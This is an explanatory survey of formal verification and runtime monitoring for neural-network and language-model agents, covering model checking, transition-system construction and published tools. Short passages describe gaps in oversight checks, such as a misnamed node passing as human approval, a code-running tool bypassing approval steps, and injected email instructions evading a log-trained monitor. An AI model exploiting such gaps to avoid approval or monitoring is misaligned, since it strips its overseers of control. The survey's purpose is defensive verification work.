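A recurrent network has hidden units whose values carry over from one step to the next. These values are the agent's memory, and its update function is hₜ = ReLU(W hₜ₋₁ + V oₜ), where h is the vector of hidden values, o is the observation, and W and V are weight matrices.

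Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, turned a recurrent network into one without memory by giving each step of a fixed-length input sequence its own copy of the hidden layer. Both networks compute the same output for sequences of that length. The method could check requirements of the form "C after k steps" and "C₁ until C₂ within k steps", with no nested temporal operators.

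The method was tested on an agent with 16 hidden units that pushes a pendulum left or right to keep it upright. The requirement was that after n steps the pendulum leans no further left than a given angle. The test also compared two ways of handling observations that the network doesn't need until later. The first multiplies them all by V at the start and carries the results forward, and the second carries the raw observations. The raw observations take far less space because the agent observes only two numbers per step but has 16 hidden units. For eight steps, carrying them reduced the problem from 11,130 variables to 4,970, and the solving time from between 240 and 693 seconds to about 0.7 seconds. In one counterexample, the pendulum starts upright and at rest, and the agent pushes it left three times in a row.

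The method takes a lot of computation because it works out each action from the whole history. A run of eight steps needs unrolled networks of lengths 1 to 8, which contain 36 copies of the hidden layer in total. Hosseini and Lomuscio's 2023 method avoids this by treating the hidden values as variables that link one step to the next, so each step adds only one copy.

### Environments that branch

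In their 2020 paper, Akintunde and colleagues let the environment choose among several next states, but their agent has no memory. They checked an aircraft collision-avoidance system that uses nine networks, each with five hidden layers of 20 units. Once a second, the system gives the pilot advice, such as to climb or descend, and the model allows the pilot three accelerations, so there are up to 3ᵏ sequences of choices after k seconds.

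The two aircraft had to be more than 100 feet apart vertically after k seconds, whatever the pilot did. The paper's formulas are in a version of CTL with time limits, but this requirement means the same in CTL and LTL.

One encoding puts all the pilot's choices into a single mixed-integer linear program (MILP). When checking six seconds of flight, it exceeded the two-hour limit for all four starting descent rates. Another encoding creates a separate problem for each of the 729 sequences of choices and solves eight at a time. It proved the requirement in 9 to 13 minutes. Violations were much quicker to find, because the tool can stop at the first problem with a solution. For the fastest descent, it found a violation at five seconds of flight in under 4 seconds of computing time.

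### Memory, branching and no time limit

Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti's *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) combines memory with branching and allows several agents. Each agent observes only part of the environment's state, and a single function replaces both act and upd. Requirements are LTL formulas whose labels are linear inequalities, such as "the angle is at most 0.1".

Checking a neural-network agent against a temporal formula is decidable if the formula looks only a fixed number of steps ahead. The published proof checks the two halves of "φ or ψ" separately, which is not enough, because some runs may satisfy only φ and others only ψ. The theorem still holds, because a solver can search for a single run that violates both.

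Without a time limit, the problem is undecidable, even for one agent in a deterministic environment that it observes completely. In the proof, the environment copies the agent's action into its next state. The proof relies on earlier results showing that a recurrent network can simulate any Turing machine. It follows that no algorithm can decide in every case whether the first component of the action eventually exceeds a given number.

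This is possible because one real number can store unlimited data. For example, we can write a sequence of bits as base-4 digits after the point, with 1 for the bit 0 and 3 for the bit 1. Let q be the resulting number. Its first bit is

ReLU(4q − 2) − ReLU(4q − 3),

because q is below 1/2 if the first digit is 1 and at least 3/4 if it is 3. Adding or removing a bit also takes only linear operations and this formula. Two such numbers can hold the tape of a Turing machine to the left and right of its head.

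Hosseini and colleagues point out an error in the journal version of the 2020 paper, in a similar proof for agents without memory. The proof relies on building a rounding function from ReLUs, which is impossible because ReLU networks are continuous and rounding is not. The gap between 1/2 and 3/4 in the encoding above makes rounding unnecessary, so the result for agents without memory still holds.

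### Three procedures and the verdicts they can give

Since no algorithm works in every case, Hosseini and colleagues use three partial ones. Path unrolling checks runs up to a fixed length k. Lasso search looks for a run that returns to an earlier joint state. The third looks for an inductive invariant, a set of states that no run can leave. The table shows which verdicts each can reach for a formula with one temporal operator. Any of the three may also end without a verdict.

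| Procedure | F φ | G φ | φ U ψ | φ R ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path unrolling | true | false | true or false | true or false |
| Lasso search | false | none | false | false |
| Inductive invariant | false | true | false | true |

Path unrolling can prove F φ by showing that every run reaches φ within k steps, but it can't refute F φ, because a run may still reach φ later. A lasso, a run that returns to an earlier joint state, refutes F φ if φ is false at every step, because the environment can repeat its choices and keep the system in the loop forever.

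The procedures can also be combined for nested formulas. For example, one can prove G F φ by finding an invariant and using path unrolling to show that every run from a state in the invariant reaches φ within k steps.

### Why a missing lasso proves nothing

A lasso requires every real number in the joint state to repeat exactly, including the agent's hidden values. If the variable-speed robot starts with a charge of exactly 1, it stands still, so its state repeats immediately and the resulting lasso refutes F (c < 1).

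The robot's charge starts at 3 and falls to 2, 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and so on. It gets ever closer to 1 but never reaches it, so F (c ≤ 1) is false. No state repeats, so a lasso search will find no counterexample at any depth.

In a finite system with N joint states, a search to depth N would determine whether the formula holds, because a run of N steps must repeat a state. A system with real-valued states can have infinitely many of them, so there is no such N.

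Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a simulated agent and its environment form a finite system. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) notes that a recurrent network with D hidden values of k bits each is a finite automaton with 2^(kD) states. With 16 values of 32 bits each, that is 2⁵¹² states, far too many to search.

Rounding can also change the verdict. In a simulator with standard 64-bit numbers, the robot's charge becomes exactly 1 after 54 steps, because the exact value is too close to 1 to store. F (c ≤ 1) is then true in the simulator but false in the model with real numbers.

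The published algorithm for lasso search can report a lasso that no run follows. It compares the set of states reachable at one step with the set reachable at a later step, and reports a lasso if the two overlap. But different runs may reach the shared state. Suppose a number starts anywhere between 0 and 1 and grows by 1 at each step. It can be 1 at the start or 1 after one step, so the sets overlap, although no run repeats a state. The algorithm would wrongly refute "the number eventually reaches 10 or more". To fix this, the tool can require both occurrences of the state to lie on the same run, which adds only linear equations.

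### Searching for an invariant

Hosseini and colleagues' tool searches for invariants from two directions at the same time. One search starts from the initial states and adds the states reachable in one step, two steps and so on, until a step adds nothing new. The other starts from all possible states and applies the step repeatedly until every remaining state satisfies φ.

For the robot that starts with a charge between 2 and 3, this proves G (c ≤ 3) after one step, because even a full battery drops to 2.5. But it can't prove G (c ≥ 1). The search from the initial states keeps adding lower charges, and the search from all states always keeps the charge 0. Yet the set of charges c ≥ 1 is an invariant, since c ≥ 1 implies c′ = (c + 1)/2 ≥ 1. A solver could confirm this in one step if someone suggested that set.

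### Faster checks and what they achieved

Before using a MILP, the tool propagates bounds, computing a range for each variable at each step from the ranges at the previous step. This is fast but ignores how variables depend on each other. For a starting charge between 2 and 3, the speed is between 1 and 2. Combining the lowest charge with the highest speed, and the highest charge with the lowest speed, gives a range of 1 to 2.5 for the next charge, although the true range is 1.5 to 2. After another step, the computed range is 0.25 to 2.5, while the true range is 1.25 to 1.5.

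Such ranges can't prove that the charge stays above 1.2, but they show that c − 1 isn't negative in either step, so δ must be 1 both times and the solver has no combinations left to try. The table compares the methods on a simulated moon lander whose network has two recurrent layers of 32 units. The requirement was that the lander's angle is within a given limit after a given number of steps, and each entry covers three limits.

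| Steps | 2019 unrolling | 2023 encoding | 2025 method with bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22–25 s | 6–7 s | at most 0.1 s |
| 5 | 7,972–8,649 s | 78–84 s | 50–56 s |
| 10 | over 10,000 s | 1,392–2,241 s | 396–553 s |

Hosseini and colleagues describe an order-of-magnitude improvement over earlier methods, but at ten steps their method improves on the 2023 encoding by about a factor of four. The gains over that encoding are larger in the first three steps, where propagated bounds are sometimes enough on their own.

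The tool checked neural networks that control a cart balancing a pole. The requirement has no time limit: the pole's angle must never exceed a given maximum, and the cart must stay near the centre. A network with 16 recurrent units failed for all four maximum angles tested, and the tool found each failure in 2 to 3 seconds. A network with two layers of 16 units passed for all four, and each proof took 5 to 12 seconds. The proofs cover runs of any length, but they apply to a piecewise-linear approximation of the cart's physics.

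For a network with a single layer of 32 units, the tool proved in 41 seconds that the pole never exceeds the tightest limit, π/40. It then ran out of time on two of the three wider limits and took more than two hours on the third. These later checks were unnecessary, because a pole that stays within π/40 also stays within any wider limit.

Formulas with "eventually" were harder to check. To check whether a pendulum eventually swings up to a given height, the tool searched up to 20 steps. With a network of 20 recurrent units, the four checks took between 36 minutes and almost two hours. With two layers of ten units, three of the four exceeded the 10,000-second limit. If the implementation follows the published lasso algorithm, a "false" verdict for these formulas still needs confirmation that a single run repeats.

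The nested formulas in the experiments all had time limits of up to nine steps for each operator. They were about two or four agents that move towards landmarks. The checking time grew almost exponentially with the limit.

### Longer runs

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, developed a faster method, CLIPPER, for networks without memory. It checks whether a system reaches a goal within T steps and avoids unsafe states until then, which is a bounded LTL requirement. It can use linear bounds that track how later states depend on earlier ones, instead of separate ranges. For the robot's first two steps, such bounds would be exact. If the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER splits the problem by fixing whether a ReLU is active or by dividing a state's range at some step. It then checks the parts in parallel on a graphics processor.

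CLIPPER took 79 seconds on a 50-step benchmark with a simulated vehicle, while two tools based on mixed-integer linear programming took 3,941 and 16,348 seconds. Of the 12 problems in a 2025 competition, CLIPPER certified six and computed the reachable states for four others whose requirements don't hold. Neither CLIPPER nor any of the five tools it was compared with solved the remaining two, which involve a quadrotor and a docking spacecraft.

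To prove that the goal is reached, CLIPPER looks for one step at which all runs are in the goal region. If every run reaches the region but at different times and then leaves, this test is inconclusive, even though "eventually" holds.

*Vancomycert* (2026) attributes the time limits of closed-loop tools to approximation errors that compound from step to step, as in the robot's bounds. A common alternative is a barrier certificate, a function whose values separate the safe states from the unsafe ones so that no step crosses the boundary. The certificate gives an inductive invariant, so there is no need to compute long runs. Another method, VerSAILLE, starts with a rule for which actions are safe in each state and a proof that following the rule keeps the system safe forever. It then checks that the network's output always obeys the rule. As with the governor for the warehouse robot, checking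 single steps is enough for runs of any length.

### Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, read the whole input instead of passing a hidden state from step to step. They use "attention" to select which earlier or later positions matter for each position. Bergsträßer and colleagues studied a simplified version in which each position attends to exactly one other. They proved that deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one input is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory. Deciding whether two such transformers accept the same inputs is equally hard.

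The proof again uses a counter. A transformer whose size is polynomial in n can check that its input is a correct record of a 2ⁿ-bit counter running from all zeros to all ones. Each position looks up the same column in the previous row and checks that the bit changed correctly. For n = 6, the counter has 64 bits, so the shortest accepted input has at least 2⁶⁴ rows.

The matching upper bound comes from translating the transformer into LTL. Any transformer of this kind has an equivalent LTL formula that is at most exponentially longer, and an algorithm using memory polynomial in the formula's length can decide whether some finite trace satisfies it. Bergsträßer and colleagues report that Sälzer and others proved in 2026 that verification is undecidable for transformers that compute with unlimited precision and use the more common types of attention.

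These results concern a transformer that reads one finite input, with no environment. They still matter for agents because, if "accept" means that the agent takes a certain action, the question becomes whether any history of observations could lead to that action. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites the EXPSPACE result as one reason why no general procedure can certify that AI systems behave as intended in open-ended use, but notes that this result describes the worst case.

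The worst case depends on extremely long inputs. If the transformer can read at most n symbols, and n counts towards the size of the problem, an accepted input is a short proof that one exists, because running the transformer on it confirms that it is accepted. The problem is then in NP, although trying every input is still impractical.

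## How is a transition system obtained for a language-model agent?

A language model with a fixed random seed is an action function like the warehouse robot's, but it has far too many possible inputs for anyone to tabulate. Every practical method therefore checks a much smaller system, and its verdict is only useful if the real agent can't do things that the smaller system rules out. Four methods are in use:

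| Method | What the states are | Where the model comes from | What a positive verdict covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query the language model in every state | States of a simulated task | A hand-written task and the language model's answers | One language model with one prompt format and one seed |
| Translate a written plan | Facts that hold after each step of the plan | A language model's translation | The translated plan |
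| Model the surrounding program | Steps of the program, such as "waiting for approval" | The program's code or design | Every choice the language model could make within that program |
| Learn from recorded runs | Combinations of yes-or-no facts | Counts of transitions in logs | Behaviour that resembles the logs |

### Querying the language model in every state

The first method joins agent and environment as for the warehouse robot, but calls the language model whenever it needs an action. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, start from a Markov decision process that someone has written by hand. An encoder turns each state into a prompt, and a parser turns the reply into an action. The algorithm works as follows:

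1. Put the initial state on a list.
2. Take a state from the list, encode it as a prompt and send it to the language model.
3. Parse the reply. If it contains no valid action, use a default action or report an error.
4. Add the transitions that can follow this action, with their probabilities, and put every new state on the list.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the list is empty, then pass the resulting Markov chain to Storm, a model checker for probabilistic systems.

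The algorithm queries the language model only once for each state, so the model must always give the same answer to the same prompt. Gross and colleagues ensure this by fixing the random seed. The agent also has no memory, and each prompt describes only the current state.

The requirements are in PCTL instead of LTL. In one task, an agent crosses a frozen lake, a 4 × 4 grid with four holes. It moves in its chosen direction with probability one third and otherwise slides to one side. In LTL model checking, the requirement "the agent never falls into the water" would fail for any agent that can fall. Storm computes the exact probability of F water, so agents can be compared by how likely they are to fall in.

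The tests compared five open language models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, with agents trained by reinforcement learning. The table gives the probability of the bad outcome:

| Task | Bad outcome | Five language models | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake | Falls into the water | 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.96, 0 | 0.18 |
| Taxi | Runs out of fuel | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Stock market | Goes bankrupt | 0.15, 0, 0, 0, no result within 5 hours | 0 |

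These language models were small even for 2025, so the numbers say little about current ones.

Mistral 7B, the language model that never falls into the water, reaches only four states with ten transitions. Only the four cells of the top row allow this. If the agent starts in the top left corner and always answers "up", the edge of the grid blocks the move and the agent can only slide along the row. The cells have 2, 3, 3 and 2 successors, which makes ten transitions. Because the agent stays in the top row, it never reaches the goal in the opposite corner. It does better than the trained agent on the safety property alone, but a second query for the probability of reaching the goal would have returned 0.

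In the taxi task, the graph for every language model has as many transitions as states, so each run is a lasso. The prompt gave only the taxi's position and fuel, listed only the four moves, and did not mention passengers. The trained agent was rewarded for carrying passengers, and its graph has 252 states, compared with 6 or 11 for the language models. One of the two language models that never ran out of fuel gave two invalid answers, so its result depends partly on how the parser handles them.

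Most of the computing time goes into the queries. The largest graph for a language model had 691 states and took 678 seconds, about one second per state. At that speed, checking a language model in the warehouse robot's 15 environment states would take 15 seconds. If the prompt also contained the history of the last five actions, there could be 185 million prompts, and querying the model with all of them would take almost six years.

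The real agent can behave in ways this model doesn't cover. If it runs with a different seed, it may choose an action that the graph doesn't contain. Gross and colleagues note that their software for running the language models didn't give access to next-token probabilities. With those probabilities, a tool could add a transition for every action the language model might choose. The graph also doesn't cover prompts that include earlier messages, because the check never used such prompts. As with any hand-written model of an environment, the real environment may respond in ways the modeller left out.

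### Translating a written plan

Some agents write a plan before they act. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to translate such a plan into a Kripke structure and an LTL formula, then checks the structure against the formula with the model checker NuSMV. The test cases come from PlanBench, a benchmark that describes objects, actions, a goal and a plan in English. The original task is to explain why a plan fails, but the paper only checks whether the plan is valid.

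The language model is given one worked example and then writes a file for NuSMV. The file contains a true-or-false variable for each fact, the initial values, and the preconditions and effects of each action. A stage variable makes the actions happen in the planned order. The requirement is F goal, which means that the goal eventually holds.

The table compares this method with asking the same language model directly whether the plan is valid. The F1 score combines precision, the share of accepted plans that are valid, with recall, the share of valid plans that are accepted.

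| Language model and method | No verdict | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, translation and NuSMV | 6.87% | 95.89% | 96.30% |
| GPT-5, direct answer | 0% | 99.59% | 99.65% |
| GPT-4o, translation and NuSMV | 34.61% | 52.06% | 51.48% |
| GPT-4o, direct answer | 0% | 80.37% | 79.95% |

Accuracy and F1 score leave out the cases without a verdict, which are mostly files that NuSMV couldn't read. If we count these cases as errors, GPT-5's accuracy with NuSMV falls to 89.3 per cent. Even without them, GPT-5 made ten times as many errors with NuSMV as when it answered directly.

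Ramani and colleagues still prefer the formal method because a direct answer comes with no guarantee. But NuSMV's guarantee applies only to the file, so it helps only if the file describes the plan correctly. NuSMV reports syntactic errors, which prevent it from reading the file, but not semantic errors, where the file's facts, actions or goal differ from those in the English text. GPT-5 rarely made syntactic errors, but some of the models it wrote passed verification without fully matching the plan.

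If a translator leaves out the warehouse robot's battery, the file is still syntactically correct, but NuSMV will accept a plan for two trips to the shelf without charging in between. That plan needs 8 units of charge, and the battery holds 4. A systematic review from August 2026 reports that only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of translations into a planning language were semantically correct on one benchmark.

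The formula can also be wrong. F goal is true if the goal holds at any moment, even if a later step undoes it. A plan normally counts as valid only if the goal holds at the end. If the robot starts at the dock and has to finish there, F dock is true for every plan. If the final state repeats forever, F G dock expresses the intended requirement.

A plan of this kind is a fixed list of actions, so its Kripke structure has a single run, and a program could check it by simulating each step in order. Almost all the difficulty is therefore in the translation.

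The transition system no longer describes the agent's behaviour once the agent departs from the plan, for example because an action fails and it has to improvise. The check does not cover that behaviour.

### Modelling the program around the language model

Most language-model agents run inside an ordinary program that controls when to call the language model, which tools to offer it and when to request human input. This program has far fewer states than the language model has possible inputs. The third method models the program and allows the language model to choose any available option at each step. Like an unrestricted environment, this over-approximates the agent's behaviour, so any property that holds in the model of the program also holds for the agent, whatever the language model chooses.

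Several popular software frameworks already describe an agent as a graph. Each node is a step, such as a call to the language model, a tool call or a human approval, and each edge leads to a permitted next step. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts this graph automatically from agents written in the frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK. In one example, an email agent sorts messages into urgent and normal, but the developer forgot to connect the step that drafts replies to normal messages to the step that sends them. Agentproof finds the dead end and prints the path that leads to it. A test would find the dead end only if it included a normal message.

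Agentproof can also check that every path to a sensitive tool passes through a human approval. It deletes all human nodes from the graph and searches for a path from the start to the tool. If it finds one, the agent can reach the tool without human approval.

To check temporal requirements, Agentproof builds a product of the graph and an automaton, as in general LTL model checking. It supports only safety properties, where any violation occurs within a finite number of steps. The automaton can therefore be an ordinary deterministic one, and the tool only has to search for a reachable violation instead of an accepting cycle. The largest product in the tests had 24 states, from a graph with 12 nodes and an automaton with two states.

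Xavier and colleagues wrote the 18 test graphs themselves and built in typical mistakes. Five graphs had structural defects and ten had no human approval step, but these counts don't show how common such mistakes are in practice. In one graph, the check found a missing review that ten random runs had not revealed. The check may raise false alarms because it treats every branch as possible, even when the program's conditions rule it out. Xavier and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

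*AgentVerify* (2026) also treats the language model as a free choice inside a finite-state machine. Each state records the kind of operation and the tool or memory involved, which gives about 120 combinations for the test agent. Developers have to define the mapping to these states by hand. The framework includes 23 LTL templates for memory, tool calls, external services and contact with people.

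The evaluation used path checking: it checked only recorded runs of 8 to 42 steps from 15 artificial scenarios, not all runs of this machine. Its accuracy was 86.67 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for a simpler method that tests conditions before and after each action. The difference was not statistically significant. An algorithm can evaluate an LTL formula exactly on a recorded run, so the errors must come from the formulas, the labels or the software.

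A third framework starts from a general design instead of an existing program. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) describes a host agent that receives a request, splits it into sub-tasks and passes these to other agents and tools. A second model tracks a sub-task through states such as "ready", "in progress", "failed" and "completed". The paper lists 16 properties for the host agent and 14 for sub-tasks, mostly in the style of CTL. It does not report running a model checker, and it leaves extracting such models from real code to future work, so the properties currently serve as a checklist.

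### What free choice can and cannot prove

If the transition system lets the language model produce any output, a proof can rely only on what the surrounding program enforces. One of the templates in *AgentVerify* forbids deceptive answers to people. This property fails in such a system unless the program detects and blocks every deceptive answer. By contrast, "the agent never deletes a file without approval" can hold if the program offers the delete tool only after an approval.

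Liveness properties cause a similar problem. If the language model can search again or finish, the graph contains a run in which it searches forever, so "the agent eventually finishes" fails. A fairness assumption would exclude this run, but nothing guarantees that the language model satisfies it. If the program instead stops the agent after 100 searches, the property holds without a fairness assumption.

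The real agent can behave in ways the model doesn't include if the model doesn't match the program. Some frameworks let an agent add nodes or edges while it runs, and Xavier and colleagues point out that the guarantee no longer holds unless someone checks the new graph. The extraction can also go wrong. It found all nodes and edges in their tests on 27 small examples, but in LangGraph it identifies human approvals by looking for "human" in the node's name. A step called "humanize_text" would therefore count as an approval and could hide the lack of a real one.

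A tool that runs arbitrary code creates a larger gap. The graph may show a single step, "run code", while the code deletes files or sends emails without going through the graph's steps for those actions. The proof that emails need approval then covers only emails sent with the email tool. To close this gap, the developer has to restrict what the code can do or give the "run code" step every label the code could make true.

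### Formulas that do not match their descriptions

Errors in formulas are as hard to notice as errors in models, because a model checker will check a wrong formula without flagging it as wrong. The published property lists contain several such errors.

One policy in Agentproof is meant to ensure that someone approves each new version of a program before it is deployed, but its formula, deploy → F approve, requires approval after deployment. The pattern "do a before b" gives a better formula, ¬deploy W approve. Agentproof's policy language can't express this directly because it has no past operators and allows no negation in front of "until". The developer can instead use the check that deletes all human nodes.

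Another policy, draft → F review, requires a review after each drafted email. According to the published definition, its automaton reports a violation only if a second draft appears before the review, so an agent that drafts one email and finishes without a review passes.

*AgentVerify* has a template for human confirmation of critical actions. The template requires confirmation within k steps after the action, so an agent can make a payment, ask about it three steps later, and still satisfy the formula.

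Three of the formulas from Allegrini and colleagues also differ from what the English text says or implies:

- "It is always possible to reach a state in which the host agent replies" is written as EF reply. This means only that a reply is possible from the initial state. The correct formula is AG EF reply, which LTL can't express.
- "A sub-task may only enter 'completed' if it was previously 'in progress'" is written as a condition on every state labelled "completed". A completed sub-task stays completed, so one step later its previous state is "completed" and the formula fails. It works only if "previous state" means the last different state.
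- "A sub-task in 'dispatching' eventually reaches 'in progress'" fails if the user cancels the sub-task at that moment, since cancellation is permanent. Allegrini and colleagues allow cancellation "at various points".

Formulas that are each correct can also conflict with each other. In the same list, every request must eventually get a reply, the host agent may reply only after it has started every sub-task, and a sub-task may start only after all the sub-tasks it depends on have completed. Suppose a financial planner has to gather market data before it calculates a risk. If gathering the data fails permanently, the risk calculation can never start. The host agent then can't send any reply, not even an error message, which violates the first requirement. It can meet all three requirements only by replacing its plan.

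Automatic translation from English doesn't solve these problems. AgentVerify's generator produced formulas that all passed its validity checks, but the correct template was among its five best matches for only 78.3 per cent of the 23 test requirements. A simple safeguard is to write one good and one bad run for each formula and evaluate the formula on both. For the deployment policy, evaluating the formula on a run that deploys first and asks for approval afterwards would have revealed the error.

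### Learning a model from recorded runs

The fourth method needs neither the agent's code nor access to the language model. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, learn a Markov chain from logs:

1. Choose yes-or-no facts that matter for safety, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen".
2. Replace each recorded state by the list of facts that are true in it.
3. Count how often each list follows each other list, and turn the counts into probabilities.
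4. Use the model checker PRISM to compute the probability that the agent stays safe from its current state on.

In one example, a household agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and the next state was "stove on" 31 of those times. The estimated probability of that transition is therefore 31/184, or about 17 per cent. While the agent runs, a monitor intervenes if the probability of staying safe falls below a threshold.

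In tests with a household agent based on GPT-4o-mini, adding a warning to the prompt reduced unsafe behaviour by 65 per cent, while task completion stayed at about 80 per cent of its original level. In driving simulations, the monitor gave a warning before every violation. The driving software combined neural networks with hand-written rules and did not use a language model, which illustrates that the method works with any agent whose states can be recorded.

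Logs may not contain rare transitions, so Wang and colleagues add 1 to the count of every transition that the developer considers possible. Suppose the warehouse robot returns from the aisle to the dock 98 times in a row, and the developer considers one other outcome possible, getting stranded. The estimated probability of getting stranded is then 1/100 per trip. Because the robot never stops working, it eventually gets stranded with probability 1 in the learned chain, even if nothing ever blocks its way in reality. Without the added counts, the estimate would be 0, which would be too low if a pallet blocked the way on one trip in a thousand. The published algorithm also takes its states only from the logs, so if no robot was ever stranded, the chain has no stranded state and adding counts makes no difference.

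### What the statistical bounds cover

Wang and colleagues prove a "probably approximately correct" bound. With enough data, the learned chain's probability of staying safe is within ε of the true chain's, with confidence at least 1 − δ. The developer chooses ε and δ.

The bound assumes a true Markov chain over the chosen facts, so the next state may depend only on the current facts. This assumption fails for the original warehouse robot if the logs record only its position. On each round trip, the robot passes through the aisle once on the way to the shelf and once on the way back, so the learned chain moves from the aisle to the shelf or the dock with probability one half each. In this chain, half of all trips from the dock return without reaching the shelf, which the real robot never does. More logs would not correct this error, because they would only make the estimate of one half more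 precise.

For a language-model agent, the missing information could be an instruction from twenty messages ago. The abstract state would need a fact that records whether the agent has received that instruction.

The amount of data needed can also be impractical. For ε = 0.05 and a failure probability of 0.01 per state, the first part of the formula gives at most about 1,060 visits to each state. This is then multiplied by the square of a number that measures how strongly small errors in single transitions affect the final result. In the driving simulations, that number was between 10⁷ and 10⁸, so the bound would require more than 10¹⁴ times as many visits. For these simulations, Wang and colleagues switch to a weaker guarantee that covers only the property being monitored. They used 30 runs per scenario, which they state is far too few for a formal guarantee, so the warnings are evidence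 that the method is useful but have no formal error bound.

### Choosing the facts automatically

In ProbGuard, the developer chooses the facts, and this choice determines whether the chain describes the agent well. *TriCEGAR* (2026) describes the same limitation in earlier work, Dynamic Probabilistic Assurance, which learns a Markov decision process while the agent runs and checks quantitative properties on it. TriCEGAR instead builds the states automatically. It learns from the logs a tree of yes-or-no questions that sorts recorded situations into abstract states, and it uses counterexamples to refine the tree.

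For the warehouse robot, a refinement could add the question "was the robot at the shelf one step ago?" This splits the aisle into two states, one for the way out and one for the way back, and removes the false prediction. As when abstractions are refined in ordinary model checking, the tool has to find a distinction that explains why the predicted run doesn't occur. It can't do this if the logs don't contain the relevant information.

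An agent may behave in ways a learned model doesn't describe whenever its situation differs from the logs, for instance after an update to the language model or a change in its tasks. An attacker can also create such a difference. If one email in ten thousand contained a malicious instruction while the logs were recorded, the learned chain assigns such instructions a low probability, but an attacker can put one in every email. A model rebuilt while the agent runs, as in *TriCEGAR*, can adapt to such changes, but only after the new behaviour has appeared in the logs.

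## What can be concluded from a run that is still going on?

The lasso algorithm needs the whole lasso, but someone who watches the warehouse robot sees only the beginning of its run. The observer usually can't tell whether the robot has started to loop, because a repeated observation doesn't prove a repeated joint state. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, give this as one reason the methods of bounded model checking don't carry over to monitoring, which checks a run against a formula while the run unfolds or from a log. But a monitor needs no model of the agent or its environment.

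### Three verdicts

An unfinished run has many possible continuations. Bauer and colleagues therefore use three verdicts for an LTL formula:

- "violated" if no infinite continuation satisfies the formula;
- "satisfied" if every infinite continuation satisfies it;
- "undecided" if some continuations satisfy it and others don't.

The first two verdicts are final. As in the definition of liveness, the continuations include traces that the robot could never produce. The last column below is for the original robot, which starts at (A, 2, back) and reaches the shelf at step 4.

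| Requirement | When it becomes "violated" | When it becomes "satisfied" | Verdict on the robot's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| G (empty → dock) | battery empty away from the dock | never | always undecided |
| F shelf | never | first shelf visit | satisfied from step 4 |
| ¬empty U shelf | battery empty before the first shelf visit | first shelf visit | satisfied from step 4 |
| G (empty → dock) ∧ F shelf | battery empty away from the dock | never | always undecided |
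| G F shelf | never | never | always undecided |

A monitor can never decide G F shelf, because whatever the robot has done so far, it may still keep returning to the shelf forever or never visit it again. *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2020) uses the term "ugly" for a finite beginning after which no final verdict is possible, and for G F shelf every finite beginning is ugly.

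The fourth requirement is not a safety property, because a robot can violate it by never reaching the shelf, with no identifiable moment of failure. A monitor can still report a stranded robot. Bauer and colleagues use such mixed properties to correct the common belief that monitoring only works for safety properties.

A monitor can also return "undecided" for a robot that is provably correct. The lasso algorithm showed that the original robot always meets its battery requirement, but a monitor given only the formula and the trace can't confirm this, however long it runs. A monitor that is also given the transition system and the current joint state can ignore impossible continuations. This is equivalent to model checking from the current state, and for the original robot it decides all five requirements at step 0.

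### How a monitor computes its verdict

A monitor can't combine the verdicts on subformulas the way the lasso table combines truth values, because a disjunction of two undecided formulas can be either satisfied or undecided. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) explains this with a pair of examples like these. Before the first observation, F shelf, F ¬shelf and F ¬dock are all undecided. But F shelf ∨ F ¬shelf is already satisfied, because the robot must be either at the shelf or somewhere else, while F shelf ∨ F ¬dock is undecided, because the robot might stay at the dock forever.

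One solution uses two Büchi automata, one for φ and one for ¬φ:

1. Delete every automaton state from which no accepting path starts.
2. As the trace comes in, keep track of all the states that each automaton could be in.
3. If the automaton for φ has no possible state left, report "violated". If the automaton for ¬φ has none left, report "satisfied". Otherwise, report "undecided".

For G F shelf, the two-state automaton for F G ¬shelf can always be in q₀, so the monitor never reports "satisfied". *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) describes how to combine the two automata in advance into one deterministic machine that gives each final verdict at the earliest possible step. Bauer and colleagues built such machines for a well-known collection of LTL specifications, and almost all had fewer than 100 states and transitions in total.

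Another solution is formula progression, which rewrites the formula after each step into what the rest of the run must satisfy. It uses the same rules as the lasso table. For example, ¬empty U shelf stays unchanged while the robot is still driving with charge left, becomes "true" when it reaches the shelf, and becomes "false" if the battery runs flat first. Amjad and colleagues proved in Isabelle/HOL that progression gives the same verdicts as the three-valued definition, provided that the program recognises every formula that is always true or always false. Recognising such formulas is PSPACE-complete.

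### Treating the log as the whole run

We can also treat the finite trace as complete, instead of asking about all its continuations. This is the approach of LTLf, whose standard reference is De Giacomo and Vardi's *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. LTLf has the same syntax as LTL, and its formulas have the meaning already used for finite paths. F and U need a witness before the trace ends, G covers only the positions in the trace, and X φ is false at the last position.

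In LTLf, a formula is always either true or false of the run so far, but its value can change with every new step. The table shows the original robot's run cut off at three different points.

| Formula | LTL, infinite run | LTLf, steps 0–3 | LTLf, steps 0–4 | LTLf, steps 0–6 | Three-valued, steps 0–6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G (empty → dock) | true | true | true | true | undecided |
| F shelf | true | false | true | true | satisfied |
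| G (low → F shelf) | true | false | true | false | undecided |
| G F shelf | true | false | true | false | undecided |
| G (shelf → X aisle) | true | true | false | true | undecided |

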